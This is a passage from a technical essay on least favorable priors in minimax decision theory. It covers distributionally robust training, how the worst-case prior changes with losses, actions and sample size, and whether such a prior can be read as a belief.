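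Lotteries also help here. If a system picks one of two networks at random for each input, its expected loss on every task is the average of theirs, and Hu, Xian and colleagues show that weightings can then reach every efficient trade-off. *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (2017) uses a procedure that approximately solves any weighted problem to find an approximately minimax lottery over solutions, through repeated play between a learner and an adversary. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (2020) proves that, for certain games between networks, a small mixture comes close to equilibrium and one larger network can reproduce that mixture. These results support a version of premise 1 for mixtures, or for networks large enough to reproduce them, but neither guarantee covers an engineer who trains and deploys a single network of a given size.

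### When reweighting changes nothing

Worst-case training can also return the model that ordinary training would have produced. Hu, Niu and colleagues proved an early result of this kind in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016). They let the adversary reweight each example separately, within a limit on how far the new distribution may be from the training distribution. Under 0–1 loss, each example is classified either correctly or incorrectly, so the adversary does best by shifting as much weight as possible to the misclassified ones. For a given limit, the resulting error depends only on the ordinary error rate. With one common measure of distance and a limit of 0.5, an error rate of 10 percent becomes 31 percent in the worst case, and 20 percent becomes 48 percent. The classifier with the lowest ordinary error therefore also has the lowest worst-case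 error, unless the adversary can push every classifier's error to 100 percent.

The prior behind such a classifier differs from the one the adversary chose. Suppose 70 percent of examples have label A, 30 percent have label B, and the inputs carry no information. With the same limit, always guessing A has a worst-case error of 62 percent, and always guessing B has one of 100 percent. Without lotteries, worst-case training picks A, as ordinary training does, so the robust classifier is a Bayes rule for the *nominal distribution*. It is not a Bayes rule for the distribution that training guarded against, because label B has a probability of 62 percent there and the best guess is B.

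In practice, engineers train with smoother losses than 0–1 loss. For these, Hu, Niu and colleagues showed that worst-case training of a linear model with a convex loss gives the same solution as ordinary training with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers. As with the diagnostic model, an observer couldn't tell from the solution whether it came from a shifted distribution or a different loss.

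The proposed remedy makes the adversary reweight whole groups, so that the correctly and incorrectly classified examples in a group gain or lose weight together. On a dataset of census records, with the two labels as the groups, ordinary training and free reweighting of individual examples both had a worst-case error of 30.4 percent. Group reweighting lowered it to 19.1 percent but raised the ordinary error from 15.3 to 18.7 percent.

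Groups don't help if the model can fit every training example, as Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (ERM, empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training). Consider a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained on squared error. Each training step moves the parameters by some combination of the training inputs. If no input is a combination of the others, exactly one parameter setting that such steps can reach fits all the examples perfectly. Reweighting the examples changes only the path to this setting, provided that training continues until the error vanishes. The same holds approximately for very wide networks if the example weights converge to positive values.

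Every group then has zero training loss, so every weighting of the groups is least favorable, and premise 1 is true but uninformative. Sagawa and colleagues saw much the same with large networks trained to recognize hair color in photographs of celebrities. On new photographs, accuracy on the worst group was 41.1 percent with both ordinary and worst-group training. With a strong penalty on large parameters, which kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, accuracy on the worst group was 37.8 percent with ordinary training and 86.7 percent with worst-group training. On photographs of birds, worst-group training did better even without the penalty, with 76.9 percent compared to 60.0 percent for ordinary training.

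In actual training, premise 1 is a theorem for convex models and trivially true for networks that fit all their training data. Worst-case training makes the most difference for networks between these two cases, where there is no general guarantee that the premise holds for a single network. Sagawa and colleagues note that, under regularity conditions, the worst-case solution is a *stationary point* of the average loss for some distribution, meaning that the gradient of the loss is zero there. But a stationary point can be a maximum, so the worst-case solution may not minimize that average loss.

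An engineer could test the premise on a particular network by training a new network with the first one's final group weights held fixed, then checking whether it does as well on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues tried a simpler weighting that counts every group equally. On the worst group, it came close to worst-group training on the bird task (88.0 against 91.4 percent) but fell well short on a language task (64.8 against 77.7 percent), though another weighting might have done better. Without such a test, the engineer with the diagnostic model can't assume even the weakest of the three conclusions, that the model is the best for a population in which the small group makes up 40 percent of patients.

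## How the least favorable prior changes with loss, actions and sample size

The inspector's least favorable prior gives "sound" a probability of 0.8 because shipping a cracked part costs four times as much as holding a sound one. If the costs change, or the inspector gets another option or another scan, this prior usually changes too, even though the parts crack as often as before. These changes are easy to calculate in small problems, and some go in an unexpected direction.

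### Changing the loss

Suppose the loss from shipping a cracked part rises from 4 to 9. If q is the probability that the part is sound, shipping now has an average loss of 9(1 − q), while holding still has an average loss of q. These are equal at q = 0.9, so the probability of a crack under the least favorable prior falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The minimax inspector becomes more cautious and ships with probability 1/10 instead of 1/5.

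The prior looks more optimistic because the decision is hardest when shipping and holding have the same average loss. With the new losses and the old prior, the inspector would hold the part, for an average loss of 0.8 instead of 1.8. Cracks have to be rarer for shipping to do as well as holding. In general, if the loss from shipping a cracked part is c times the loss from holding a sound one, the least favorable prior puts probability c/(1 + c) on "sound", so it makes cracks less likely as the harm from shipping one increases.

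The same thing happens when estimating a success rate θ from x successes in n trials. The relevant priors are Beta distributions. Under squared error, a Bayesian who starts with Beta(a, b) estimates θ as (x + a)/(n + a + b), as if the data had included a extra successes and b extra failures. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, and raising a and b equally from there concentrates the prior around 1/2.

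For 100 trials and squared error, Beta(5, 5) is least favorable (derived below). If the squared error is divided by θ(1 − θ), the observed frequency x/n has a risk of exactly 1/n whatever θ is, because its variance is θ(1 − θ)/n. Since x/n is also the Bayes rule for the uniform prior under this loss, Hoff concludes that x/n is minimax, and the uniform prior is least favorable. The new loss gives errors more weight when the true rate is near 0 or 1. Missing by 0.01 counts about 25 times as much when the true rate is 0.01 as when it is 0.5, which could suit someone estimating the rate of a rare side effect.

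A third loss leads to a third prior. Sweeting, Datta and Ghosh (2006), in *Nonsubjective Priors via Predictive Relative Entropy Regret*, studied forecasts of future observations, using a logarithmic penalty measured relative to the penalty from Jeffreys' prior, a standard default. They found that Jeffreys' prior is itself minimax in large samples with a single unknown number, though it need not be with several. For a success rate, Jeffreys' prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2), whose density is highest near 0 and 1.

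| Loss | Least favorable prior for 100 trials | Prior probability that θ is below 0.1 | Estimate or forecast after 10 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Beta(5, 5) | 0.0009 | 0.136 |
| Squared error divided by θ(1 − θ) | Beta(1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| Logarithmic forecast penalty (large-sample result) | Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.20 | 0.104 |

The estimates in the last column are fairly close because 100 trials outweigh any of these priors. The priors themselves differ widely, and the probability that θ is below 0.1 is over 200 times as high in the last row as in the first.

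Geneticists face this choice when they estimate how common a gene variant is. *On the Bayesness, minimaxity and admissibility of point estimators of allelic frequencies* (Martínez, Khare and Elzo, 2015) derives minimax estimates for both versions of squared error. Each animal carries two copies of a gene, so 50 animals have 100 copies. If 10 of these are the variant, the minimax estimate of its frequency is 0.136 under squared error and 0.100 under the weighted version.

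In this field, a prior can also come from biology. Martínez and colleagues cite work from the 1930s by the geneticist Sewall Wright, who showed that under recurrent mutation a variant's frequency follows a Beta distribution whose parameters depend on the mutation rates and the effective population size. The least favorable prior under squared error is also a Beta distribution, but its parameters depend on how many animals the researchers sampled.

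### Changing the actions

With the original losses, suppose the inspector can also send the part for a detailed inspection, which has a loss of 0.2 if the part is sound and 0.9 if it is cracked. The average loss from inspection is 0.2q + 0.9(1 − q), or 0.9 − 0.7q. Under the old prior of 0.8, this is 0.34, compared with 0.8 for shipping or holding, so the decision is now easy.

Nature can raise the expected loss from inspection by lowering q, but this helps Nature only until holding becomes equally good, when 0.9 − 0.7q = q. The least favorable prior puts 9/17, or about 0.53, on "sound". Shipping has an expected loss of 1.88 under this prior, so the minimax inspector never ships. The inspector holds the part with probability 7/17 and has it inspected otherwise, for an expected loss of 0.53 in either state. Adding the inspection option raises the probability of a crack under the least favorable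 prior from 0.20 to 0.47.

A new action can change the least favorable prior only if it does better than the existing actions under that prior. Adding the option to repair any part at a cost of 0.9, for example, leaves the prior at 0.8.

A similar dependence appears in clinical trials and other experiments that compare several treatments. Joo (2025), in *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs*, considers someone who sees one noisy average result for each treatment and must choose a treatment, with regret as the loss. Joo proves that the least favorable prior needs only as many scenarios as there are treatments. Each scenario lists the true effects of all the treatments, and each treatment is best in exactly one scenario. If researchers add a fourth treatment to a trial of three, the prior needs a fourth scenario with positive probability.

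### Changing the amount of data

The inspector's scan, which is right nine times in ten, changes the least favorable prior even before anyone sees a reading. If q is the prior probability of no crack, following the scan and always holding have the same average loss when 0.1q + 0.4(1 − q) = q, which gives q = 4/13, or about 0.31. The least favorable prior therefore puts the probability of a crack at about 0.69, compared with 0.2 without the scan.

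If the inspector has two independent scans, the prior goes back to 0.8, and with three it is 0.31 again. The prior changes because it depends on which readings leave the inspector undecided. With these losses, that happens when the odds on "sound" after the scans are 4 to 1. With two scans, the inspector is undecided when they disagree. A good and a bad reading cancel out, so the odds must have started at 4 to 1. With one scan, the inspector is undecided after a good reading, which multiplies the odds by 9, so they must have started at 4 to 9. With three scans, two good readings and a bad one have the same effect as a single good reading, so the starting odds are again 4 to 9.

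The binomial problem shows a steadier trend. Under squared error, the risk of the Bayes estimate for Beta(a, b) is its variance plus its squared bias:

R(θ) = [nθ(1 − θ) + (a − (a + b)θ)²] / (n + a + b)².

If some a and b make the risk the same for every θ, the estimate's average risk under its own prior equals its highest risk. By the argument in the first section, the estimate is then minimax and the prior is least favorable. In the numerator of the risk, θ² has the coefficient (a + b)² − n, and θ has the coefficient n − 2a(a + b). Both are zero when a = b = √n/2. The least favorable prior is therefore Beta(√n/2, √n/2), and the minimax estimate is (x + √n/2)/(n + √n), with risk 1/[4(1 + √n)²] for every θ.

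| Number of trials | Least favorable prior | Its standard deviation | Prior probability that θ is below 0.2 | Range of θ where the minimax estimate has lower risk than x/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.13 to 0.87 |
| 100 | Beta(5, 5) | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.29 to 0.71 |
| 10,000 | Beta(50, 50) | 0.05 | Less than one in a billion | 0.43 to 0.57 |

Planning more trials makes the prior more concentrated, as if the experimenter knew more about θ beforehand. In practice this does little harm to the final estimate, because the prior is equivalent to √n imaginary trials, a shrinking share of the total. If a tenth of the trials succeed, the minimax estimate is 0.136 after 100 trials and 0.104 after 10,000.

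Under squared error, no prior is least favorable at every sample size, even though many priors lead to the same minimax estimates, as the previous section showed. Every least favorable prior for n trials must produce the minimax estimates, and these determine the prior's first n + 1 moments. Its variance must therefore be 1/[4(√n + 1)], which is different for every n.

Under the weighted loss, however, the uniform prior is least favorable for any number of trials. The least favorable prior often, but not always, changes with the sample size, and whether it does can depend on the loss.

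### The likelihood principle

Suppose an experimenter has seen 10 successes in 100 trials. If the study ends there, the minimax estimate under squared error is 15/110, or 0.136. If these are the first 100 of a planned 10,000 trials, the least favorable prior is Beta(50, 50), and its posterior mean is 60/200, or 0.30. The data are the same in both cases, and only the planned number of trials differs.

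This conflicts with the *likelihood principle*, which holds that two results carry the same evidence about θ if their probabilities, as functions of θ, are proportional. The probability of 10 successes in 100 trials is proportional to θ¹⁰(1 − θ)⁹⁰, whether or not more trials will follow. A Bayesian who keeps the same prior for every conceivable experiment on a question, as Savage requires, obeys the principle automatically, because the data affect the posterior only through this function. The inspector's probabilities also violate the principle, because after one good reading the probability of "sound" is 0.80 if there is only one scan but 0.97 if a second is still to come.

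An experimenter who completes all 10,000 trials never has to report the estimate of 0.30. The conflict matters in practice if the money runs out after 100 trials. Keeping the prior for 10,000 trials would then mean estimating θ as (x + 50)/200, which has a worst-case risk of 0.0625, about 30 times the minimax risk for 100 trials. Someone who cares about the worst case would therefore switch to the prior for 100 trials and report 0.136.

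This shows that the minimax experimenter isn't updating a single prior across different studies. It doesn't refute minimax estimation, because many statisticians don't accept the likelihood principle, and standard significance tests violate it too. Under the weighted loss, these two plans no longer conflict, since the uniform prior gives an estimate of 0.10 after the first 100 trials under either plan.

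### A measurement with known limits

The number of values to which the least favorable prior assigns positive probability can also depend on the amount of data. Suppose an instrument measures an unknown quantity θ with normally distributed errors of variance 1, θ must lie between −m and m, and the loss is squared error. According to *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022), the least favorable prior for small m puts probability 1/2 on each endpoint. The minimax estimate after a reading x is then m·tanh(mx), which varies smoothly with x and stays strictly between −m and m.

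This works for m up to about 1.06. Beyond that, the estimate has a higher risk at θ = 0 than at the endpoints, so moving some probability to the middle makes the prior less favorable. As m grows further, the least favorable prior spreads over more points. *Fisher Information and Support Complexity of Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that for large m the number of points grows at least in proportion to m√(log m), which is faster than m.

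The least favorable prior depends on the size of m relative to the error, so taking more readings has the same effect as widening the limits. If θ lies between −1 and 1, one reading gives m = 1, and the least favorable prior puts all its probability on −1 and 1. Averaging two readings reduces the error, which puts the limits 1.41 standard errors from zero, and the two-point prior is no longer least favorable. With 100 readings the limits are 10 standard errors from zero, and the least favorable prior has many points, including values that had zero probability under the prior for one reading.

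### Deciding on a policy

The same dependence arises in recent economics research. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, consider a researcher who has an estimate of a policy's net benefit and can recommend the policy, reject it, or pay for a follow-up study before deciding. Regret is the cost of any follow-up plus, if the final decision is wrong, the size of the benefit missed or harm caused.

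When a follow-up study is too expensive to run, the minimax researcher recommends the policy if the estimate is positive. If the true effect is Δ and the estimate has standard error s, the expected regret is |Δ| times the probability that the estimate has the wrong sign. Expected regret is low for small effects, because a wrong choice does little harm, and for large effects, because a wrong choice is unlikely. It is highest when |Δ| is about 0.75s, so the least favorable prior puts probability 1/2 on each of +0.75s and −0.75s.

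If the follow-up study is free and as precise as the first, the researcher always runs it, the combined standard error falls to s/√2, and the two values in the least favorable prior move to about +0.53s and −0.53s. The lower cost of a second study changes the prior, even though the policy and the first study are the same.

Epanomeritakis and Viviano prove that a researcher should be more willing to decide immediately when the follow-up is more expensive. With a fixed prior, this would follow at once, because raising the cost makes waiting less attractive and changes nothing else. In the minimax problem, raising the cost also changes the least favorable prior, and thus the expected benefit of waiting, so they needed a separate argument.

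This dependence also matters to an agency that can afford follow-ups for only some of its policies. Suppose the agency uses one prior for the effects of all the policies, but some of the initial studies are much more precise than others. Epanomeritakis and Viviano show that the agency's worst-case regret can then exceed the lowest attainable level by a fixed proportion, however many policies there are. They explain that this happens because the least favorable prior can differ between policies. In the simple case without follow-ups, that prior puts the effects at ±0.75 for a study with a standard error of 1, and at ±0.075 for a study with a standard error of 0.1.

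Joo proves a general version of this scaling for normally distributed results. When the sample size increases by a factor of n, the effects in every scenario of the least favorable prior shrink by a factor of √n, while the probabilities of the scenarios stay the same. For example, with 100 times as many patients, the differences between treatments are a tenth as large.

All of this assumes that the researcher minimizes regret. Epanomeritakis and Viviano point out that someone who minimized worst-case loss instead would never approve a policy, because any rule that sometimes approves could approve a harmful one. A prior that puts probability one on harm would then be least favorable, however large the study.

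### Learning from signals of unknown quality

*Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of how the prior depends on the amount of data. In its model, a person receives n signals about which of two equally likely states is true. Each signal points to the true state with probability π, but the person knows only that π is between 1/2 (pure noise) and 1 (always right). After counting the signals, the person announces a probability for one of the states. The regret is the squared difference between this probability and the one that someone who knew π would announce. Nature chooses a distribution over π, which serves as the prior.

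Che and colleagues want one rule for interpreting the signals across many different decisions, because working out a new interpretation for every task takes effort and because the source of the signals has a single quality that can't change with the decision. If a person instead chose a worst-case belief separately for each decision, as in much earlier work, that belief would depend heavily on the payoffs and would usually put all the probability on one state.

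One way to keep the rule the same from one task to the next is to add up the regret over a range of future decisions. For instance, an inspector might need to be 99 percent sure that some parts are sound before shipping them, but only 60 percent sure for others. Squared error corresponds to giving every such threshold equal weight, while a logarithmic penalty gives far more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. The rule still depends on these weights.

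The least favorable prior also depends on the sample size n. With one signal, the person announces some probability a for the state that the signal favors. Someone who knew π would announce π, so the regret is (π − a)², and the worst case is either π = 1/2 or π = 1. These two cases give equal regret when a = 3/4. The least favorable prior puts probability 1/2 on each, and the Bayesian answer under that prior is also 3/4.

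With two signals, Nature still mixes pure noise with perfect signals, but the probability of noise rises to 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The person announces 0.79 if the signals agree and 0.50 if they don't. Someone who kept the one-signal prior would announce 0.83 when the signals agree, and would have an expected regret of 0.056 if the signals were pure noise. The minimax rule's expected regret is never more than 0.043.

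With three signals, the least favorable prior no longer includes perfect signals and instead mixes noise with signals that are sometimes wrong. If the signals could only be noise or perfect, the person could react strongly when they all agreed and cautiously otherwise. Imperfect signals make such agreement less decisive. In simulations with 3 to 18 signals, the quality of the informative signals fell steadily toward 1/2 as the number of signals grew.

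For large n, the least favorable prior puts a probability of about 0.52 on the signals being pure noise and the rest on a quality of about 1/2 + 0.8/√n, which is 0.58 for 100 signals and 0.508 for 10,000. If the signals were much better than that, the person could work out from the data both how good they were and which state was true. If they were much worse, even someone who knew π would learn nothing from them, so there would be nothing to regret. Because the signals in this prior get weaker as their number grows, the worst-case regret never falls to zero. Che and colleagues prove that the 1/√n rate also holds for signals with more than two values and for every scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, not just squared error.

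They minimize regret because minimizing the worst-case loss would have a trivial solution here too. Nature would always choose pure noise, so the person would ignore the data and learn nothing. The least favorable prior would then be the same for every n.

A source's actual quality stays the same however many signals someone collects from it. If π is fixed at any value above 1/2, a person who uses the minimax rule eventually learns the true state, but their error shrinks only roughly like e^(−C√n), where C is a constant. The error of someone who knows π shrinks exponentially in n. Suppose each signal is right 60 percent of the time and 60 out of 100 favor one state. Someone who knows the quality would give that state a probability of 0.9997, while the minimax answer is only about 0.88 by the large-sample formula of Che and colleagues.

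## Whether a prior that varies with the problem can be a belief

The inspector's least favorable prior puts the probability of a crack at 0.20, 0.10, 0.47 or 0.69, depending on the costs, the available actions and the number of scans. Whether this prior can be a belief depends on why it varies. The variation alone doesn't rule this out, because beliefs vary too. For example, an inspector who hears that the furnace overheated last night will revise the probability of a crack.

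Three features help distinguish a belief from a number that someone merely uses in a calculation. A belief stays the same when only the stakes change, the person who holds it can use it in many decisions, and it changes in response to evidence. If adopting a prior means believing it, as the strong reading of premise 2 requires, the least favorable prior should have all three features.

### When only the stakes move

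Suppose the factory's largest customer renegotiates its contract, and the loss from shipping a cracked part rises from 4 to 9. The parts haven't changed, so the higher loss alone gives an inspector no reason to become more confident that a part is sound. The new contract can be evidence about the parts if, for instance, the customer demanded it because its last delivery was full of cracks. But then the inspector should revise the probability because of those cracks, and would have the same reason to do so if the loss had stayed at 4.

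An inspector may say "I believe it's sound" about a part for a toy and refuse to say it about a part for an aircraft. One could object on these grounds that people do believe less when more is at stake, but the simplest explanation is that the inspector wants more confidence before vouching for the aircraft part. The same credence of 0.97 can be enough for the toy and too low for the aircraft.

The least favorable prior lacks this feature. Doubling both of the inspector's losses does not change the prior, but switching to the new contract halves its probability of a crack.

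### One belief for many decisions

Someone who thinks that one part in five is cracked can use this belief to decide whether to ship a part, how many spares to order and whether to have the furnace checked. People can also form beliefs before they know how they will use them. *You've Got to Be Efficient* (Adusumilli, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who must decide whether to approve a drug that a company has tested. She could form a prior about the drug's effect from related studies, without reference to the company's trial. The least favorable prior enters only when Alice can't settle on a single prior and wants protection against all of them.

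A side bet shows how far such a prior can be from a belief. Suppose someone offers the inspector a ticket that pays 1 if the part is cracked. An inspector who believes the probability of a crack is 0.2 will buy the ticket at any price below 0.2 and refuse it at any price above 0.2.

Now suppose the inspector minimizes the maximum regret instead. If the ticket costs c, buying it has regret c when the part is sound, and refusing it has regret 1 − c when the part is cracked. If the part is sound with probability q, the average regrets of buying and refusing are qc and (1 − q)(1 − c), which are equal when q = 1 − c. The least favorable prior therefore sets the probability of a crack equal to c, the price the seller chose. That probability is 0.05 if the ticket costs 0.05 and 0.60 if it costs 0.60.

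These numbers can't both be one person's credences about the same part. A trader could sell such a person a ticket for 0.60, buy it back for 0.05, and keep the difference whether or not the part was cracked.

Che and colleagues' least favorable prior comes closer to having this feature, since it applies to a range of tasks, but it still changes with the number of signals.

### Learning from earlier cases

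A belief should also respond to experience. *Asymptotically Subminimax Solutions of Compound Statistical Decision Problems*, published by the statistician Herbert Robbins in 1951, contains a good test of this. Someone has to classify a long series of cases, each with a true value of +1 or −1. The person sees only one measurement per case, which equals the true value plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. The loss is the share of cases the person gets wrong.

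The minimax rule is to judge each true value by the sign of its measurement. It fails when the noise exceeds 1 in the wrong direction, which happens 15.9 percent of the time whatever the true values are. Under the least favorable prior, each true value is an independent toss of a fair coin, so earlier cases carry no information about later ones and comparing them doesn't help.

Suppose 90 percent of the true values are +1. The measurements then average about 0.8, since 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Conversely, if the measurements average m, the estimated share of +1 is (1 + m)/2. With a share of 90 percent, the odds on +1 after a measurement of x are 9e^(2x), which is above 1 whenever x is above −1.10. Moving the cutoff from 0 to −1.10 misclassifies over half of the rare −1 cases but fewer than 2 percent of the +1 cases, so the overall error rate falls to 7.0 percent.

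| Share of cases that are +1 | Error rate of the minimax rule | Error rate once the share is known |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 70% | 15.9% | 13.9% |
| 90% | 15.9% | 7.0% |
| 99% | 15.9% | 1.0% |

Robbins's alternative rule estimates the share from the measurements and sets the cutoff accordingly. In a long series, its error rate approaches the values in the last column. Its worst-case error rate is slightly higher than the minimax rule's, because the estimated cutoff is a little off when the cases are evenly split. With 100 cases the difference is less than half a percentage point, and it vanishes as the series gets longer.

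Someone with the least favorable prior learns about each case by updating correctly on its measurement, but starts every case at 50 percent regardless of earlier results. Even if the average over 1,000 cases were 0.8, about 18 standard deviations from the average expected under the fair-coin prior, case 1,001 would still start at 50 percent.

People usually choose the minimax rule because they have no idea what the share is, but the least favorable prior represents someone who is sure about it because they are certain that a fair coin determined each true value. A defender could call this an unusually stubborn belief, since such a person would ignore the average. A prior that spreads the share evenly between 0 and 1 would better represent people's ignorance. Someone with that prior would learn the share from the data and have nearly the same error rates as Robbins's rule.

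### A device for caution

If the least favorable prior isn't a belief, it needs another description. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent have developed one over two decades of work on people who distrust their own models. *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* (Hansen and Sargent, 2004) gives an early version, for planning over many periods. A household, for example, may have to decide how much to save while its income fluctuates. Under standard assumptions, it can first find the best plan for a known sequence of incomes and then replace the future incomes with forecasts. The forecasts have the first mark of belief, because they depend only on the household's statistical model of income and not on what it wants or how much it has saved.

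A household that distrusts its model can use the same two steps, but it must take its forecasts from a distorted model. The distortion comes from a game against an imaginary opponent who tries to make the household worse off, so it depends on the household's preferences and can depend on its savings. Two households with the same income history and the same original model could therefore forecast income differently because one has more savings.

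Hansen and Sargent use the language of belief when they write that the decision maker "purposively distorts beliefs" and that the distorted model is the only belief that rationalizes the resulting choices. This supports the weak reading of premise 2, on which the household acts as someone with that belief would. But the household keeps its original model, which it regards as a good approximation, and distorts it on purpose. If either model represents what the household believes about its income, it is the original one.

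Hansen and Sargent are more explicit in a book chapter, *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, where they describe the worst-case prior as "a device to implement robustness". They don't mean its probabilities to be ones that anyone holds with full confidence, and they point out that these probabilities depend on the utility function and the constraints of the problem.

The mathematics makes this dependence plain. Suppose a decision maker has a baseline prior π₀ and considers other priors, subject to a penalty that grows with their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the baseline. For a rule δ, the worst-case prior is then proportional to

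π₀(θ) · exp(R(θ, δ)/ξ),

where ξ sets the size of the penalty. The risk R appears in the formula, so changing the losses changes the prior directly.

Take an inspector whose best guess is that one part in a thousand is cracked, and let ξ = 1. If shipping a cracked part causes a loss of 4, the cautious inspector ships every part, and the worst-case probability of a crack is 0.05. If the loss is 5, the inspector still ships every part, but the worst-case probability is 0.13. If the loss is 9, the inspector ships only 57 percent of the time, and the worst-case probability is 0.10. The inspector's best guess is one in a thousand in all three cases. An engineer uses a number in much the same way when designing a bridge for twice the load they expect.

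A prior that is only a device can still be worth examining. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent suggest varying the penalties and watching how the worst-case distribution changes. This can show decision makers which of their doubts matter most for the choice they face.

### Good's test

I. J. Good took a stricter view. In 1952 he proposed that a minimax solution is reasonable if and only if its least favorable prior is reasonable according to the user's beliefs. This amounts to the strongest form of premise 3. *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2022) opens with his proposal.

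If the least favorable prior matches someone's beliefs, the minimax rule is a best choice for that person by ordinary Bayesian standards. But this match isn't necessary, because the same rule can also be best under a different prior. Tanaka's one-trial forecasts, for instance, are best under both a three-point prior, which is the least favorable, and a smooth one. The three-point prior would be absurd for most medical treatments, but someone who finds the smooth prior reasonable has no reason to reject the forecasts.

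The worst-case distribution can even be one that the decision maker has ruled out. Hansen and Sargent (2022) show how this happens when people want plans they won't later regret. Suppose an inspector thinks that a machine cracks either 1 percent of parts all year or 5 percent all year. One way to keep the inspector's worst-case plans consistent over time is to enlarge the set of possibilities to include every month-by-month combination, such as 1 percent in January and 5 percent in February. The worst case over the enlarged set may be a combination in which the rate changes, although the inspector thinks it can't. A plan that is best for that combination has an as-if prior that the inspector disbelieves.

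This counts heavily against the strong reading of premise 2. It also gives the inspector a reason to question the plan, as Good would have wanted. Hansen and Sargent themselves regard implausible added distributions as a defect and prefer a method with a penalty for such cases.

### An agent with one decision to make

The first two marks concern changes from one problem to another, but some agents may never face a second problem. Suppose an agent only ever makes one decision. Its losses, actions and data are fixed, so if its problem has a unique least favorable prior, that prior is fixed too.

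But an agent's beliefs also affect what it would have done in other circumstances. Suppose two inspectors each handle a single part and ship it with probability 1/5. The first believes that the probability of a crack is 0.2, so he is indifferent between shipping and holding the part and decides by a random draw. The second is guarding against the worst case. If the loss from shipping a cracked part had been 9, the first would have held the part, while the second would have shipped it with probability 1/10. Only the first believes that the probability of a crack is 0.2, even though both behave identically in the one decision they make.

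If only actual behavior counts, the second inspector has the belief too. But "belief" then loses most of its meaning, since an inspector who follows the scan would again hold many conflicting credences at once.

Some agents may also be so simple that there is no fact about what they would do if their losses were different. For them, the first two marks don't settle whether the prior is a belief. That removes an objection to calling it one but gives no reason to do so. The prior is still useful for such agents, since it remains a stable and compact description of the situation in which their rule is best.

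### A real opponent

The case for belief is much stronger if a real opponent picks the state. Suppose a saboteur decides which parts to crack, knows the inspector's losses and wants to make them as high as possible. If both sides play well, the saboteur cracks 20 percent of the parts when the loss from shipping a cracked part is 4, and 10 percent when it is 9.

The saboteur cracks fewer parts under the new contract because an inspector who still expected 20 percent would simply hold everything.

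An inspector who understands this should believe that the probability of a crack is 0.2 under the old contract and 0.1 under the new one. This doesn't conflict with the first mark, because the new contract changes what the saboteur will do and is therefore evidence about the parts. The inspector can also use the 0.1 figure for other purposes, such as ordering spares. So in this case the least favorable prior is a well-founded belief.

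But this depends on demanding assumptions. The saboteur must want the losses the inspector wants to avoid, including the loss of 1 from holding a sound part. A saboteur who cares only about getting cracked parts shipped has no reason to leave any part sound. The saboteur must also know the losses and choose well. If the records show that only 5 percent of parts are cracked, the inspector should believe that figure.

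Even then, the inspector might sensibly keep the minimax rule. Shipping every part would have an average loss of only 0.2 at the current rate, but a saboteur who noticed could start cracking more parts. An inspector who kept the rule would believe that 5 percent of parts are cracked while following a rule whose least favorable prior is 20 percent. So the presence of an opponent can justify the rule without making its prior a belief.

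How much this helps the claim about worst-case training depends on the application. People who put stickers on stop signs to fool a vision system are roughly opponents of this kind, but nobody assigns patients to demographic groups to raise a diagnostic model's losses.

### Priors that depend on the experiment

Another defense starts from the fact that respected Bayesians already use priors that vary with the problem. José Bernardo developed the best-known examples, *reference priors*. He explains in a dialogue with two colleagues, *Non-informative priors do not exist* (Bernardo, Irony and Singpurwalla, 1997), that a reference prior maximizes the information that data from a given kind of experiment are expected to supply about a chosen quantity. With a single well-behaved unknown, it is Jeffreys' prior, which is also minimax for forecasting in large samples. The defense therefore concerns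 a prior closely related to the least favorable prior.

Reference priors depend on the design of the experiment. If someone runs a fixed 100 trials and sees 10 successes, the reference prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2) and the estimated success rate is 0.104. If they instead planned to stop at the tenth success, and this also took 100 trials, the reference prior is different and the estimate is 0.0995.

Bernardo's reference priors also depend on which quantity the researcher wants to know. Suppose 100 unknown quantities are all zero, and someone measures each of them once with normally distributed errors of variance 1. A flat prior gives sensible estimates of the individual quantities, but it puts the sum of their squares at about 200, give or take 24, when the true sum is zero. Bernardo avoids such results by using a different prior when the sum of squares is the quantity of interest.

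Two statisticians objected in comments published with the dialogue. Dennis Lindley complained that two people with the same knowledge about a question would get different priors if they had different kinds of data. Philip Dawid pointed out that the resulting probabilities don't obey the ordinary rules of probability. Someone who uses one prior for the individual quantities and another for the sum of their squares will give probabilities for the sum that contradict those for the individual quantities.

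Bernardo replied that Dawid's argument "would indeed be devastating" if reference priors were supposed to describe a person's beliefs. He saw them as a way to work out what someone could conclude from the data if prior knowledge contributed as little as possible about a particular quantity. Comparing that conclusion with the one from one's own prior shows how much the prior matters. Bernardo interprets probability as personal belief, but he wouldn't always bet according to a reference analysis. He also agreed with Lindley that people making a decision should try to use a prior that reflects what they know, although he thought this nearly impossible in models with many unknowns.

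This defense saves the method by giving up the claim that the prior is a belief, and it counts against premise 3. Bernardo adopts a prior without having to believe it, and defends it publicly by explaining which question it is used to answer and how well the results perform. Kadane would still want a decision maker to state an opinion, and Bernardo largely agrees.

Reference priors are derived by assuming that the experiment could be repeated without limit, so they don't depend on the number of observations. Mattingly and colleagues (2018), and later Abbott and Machta, defend priors that depend on this number. They argue that when a model has far more parameters than a realistic amount of data can determine, a prior designed for unlimited data can bias the conclusions.

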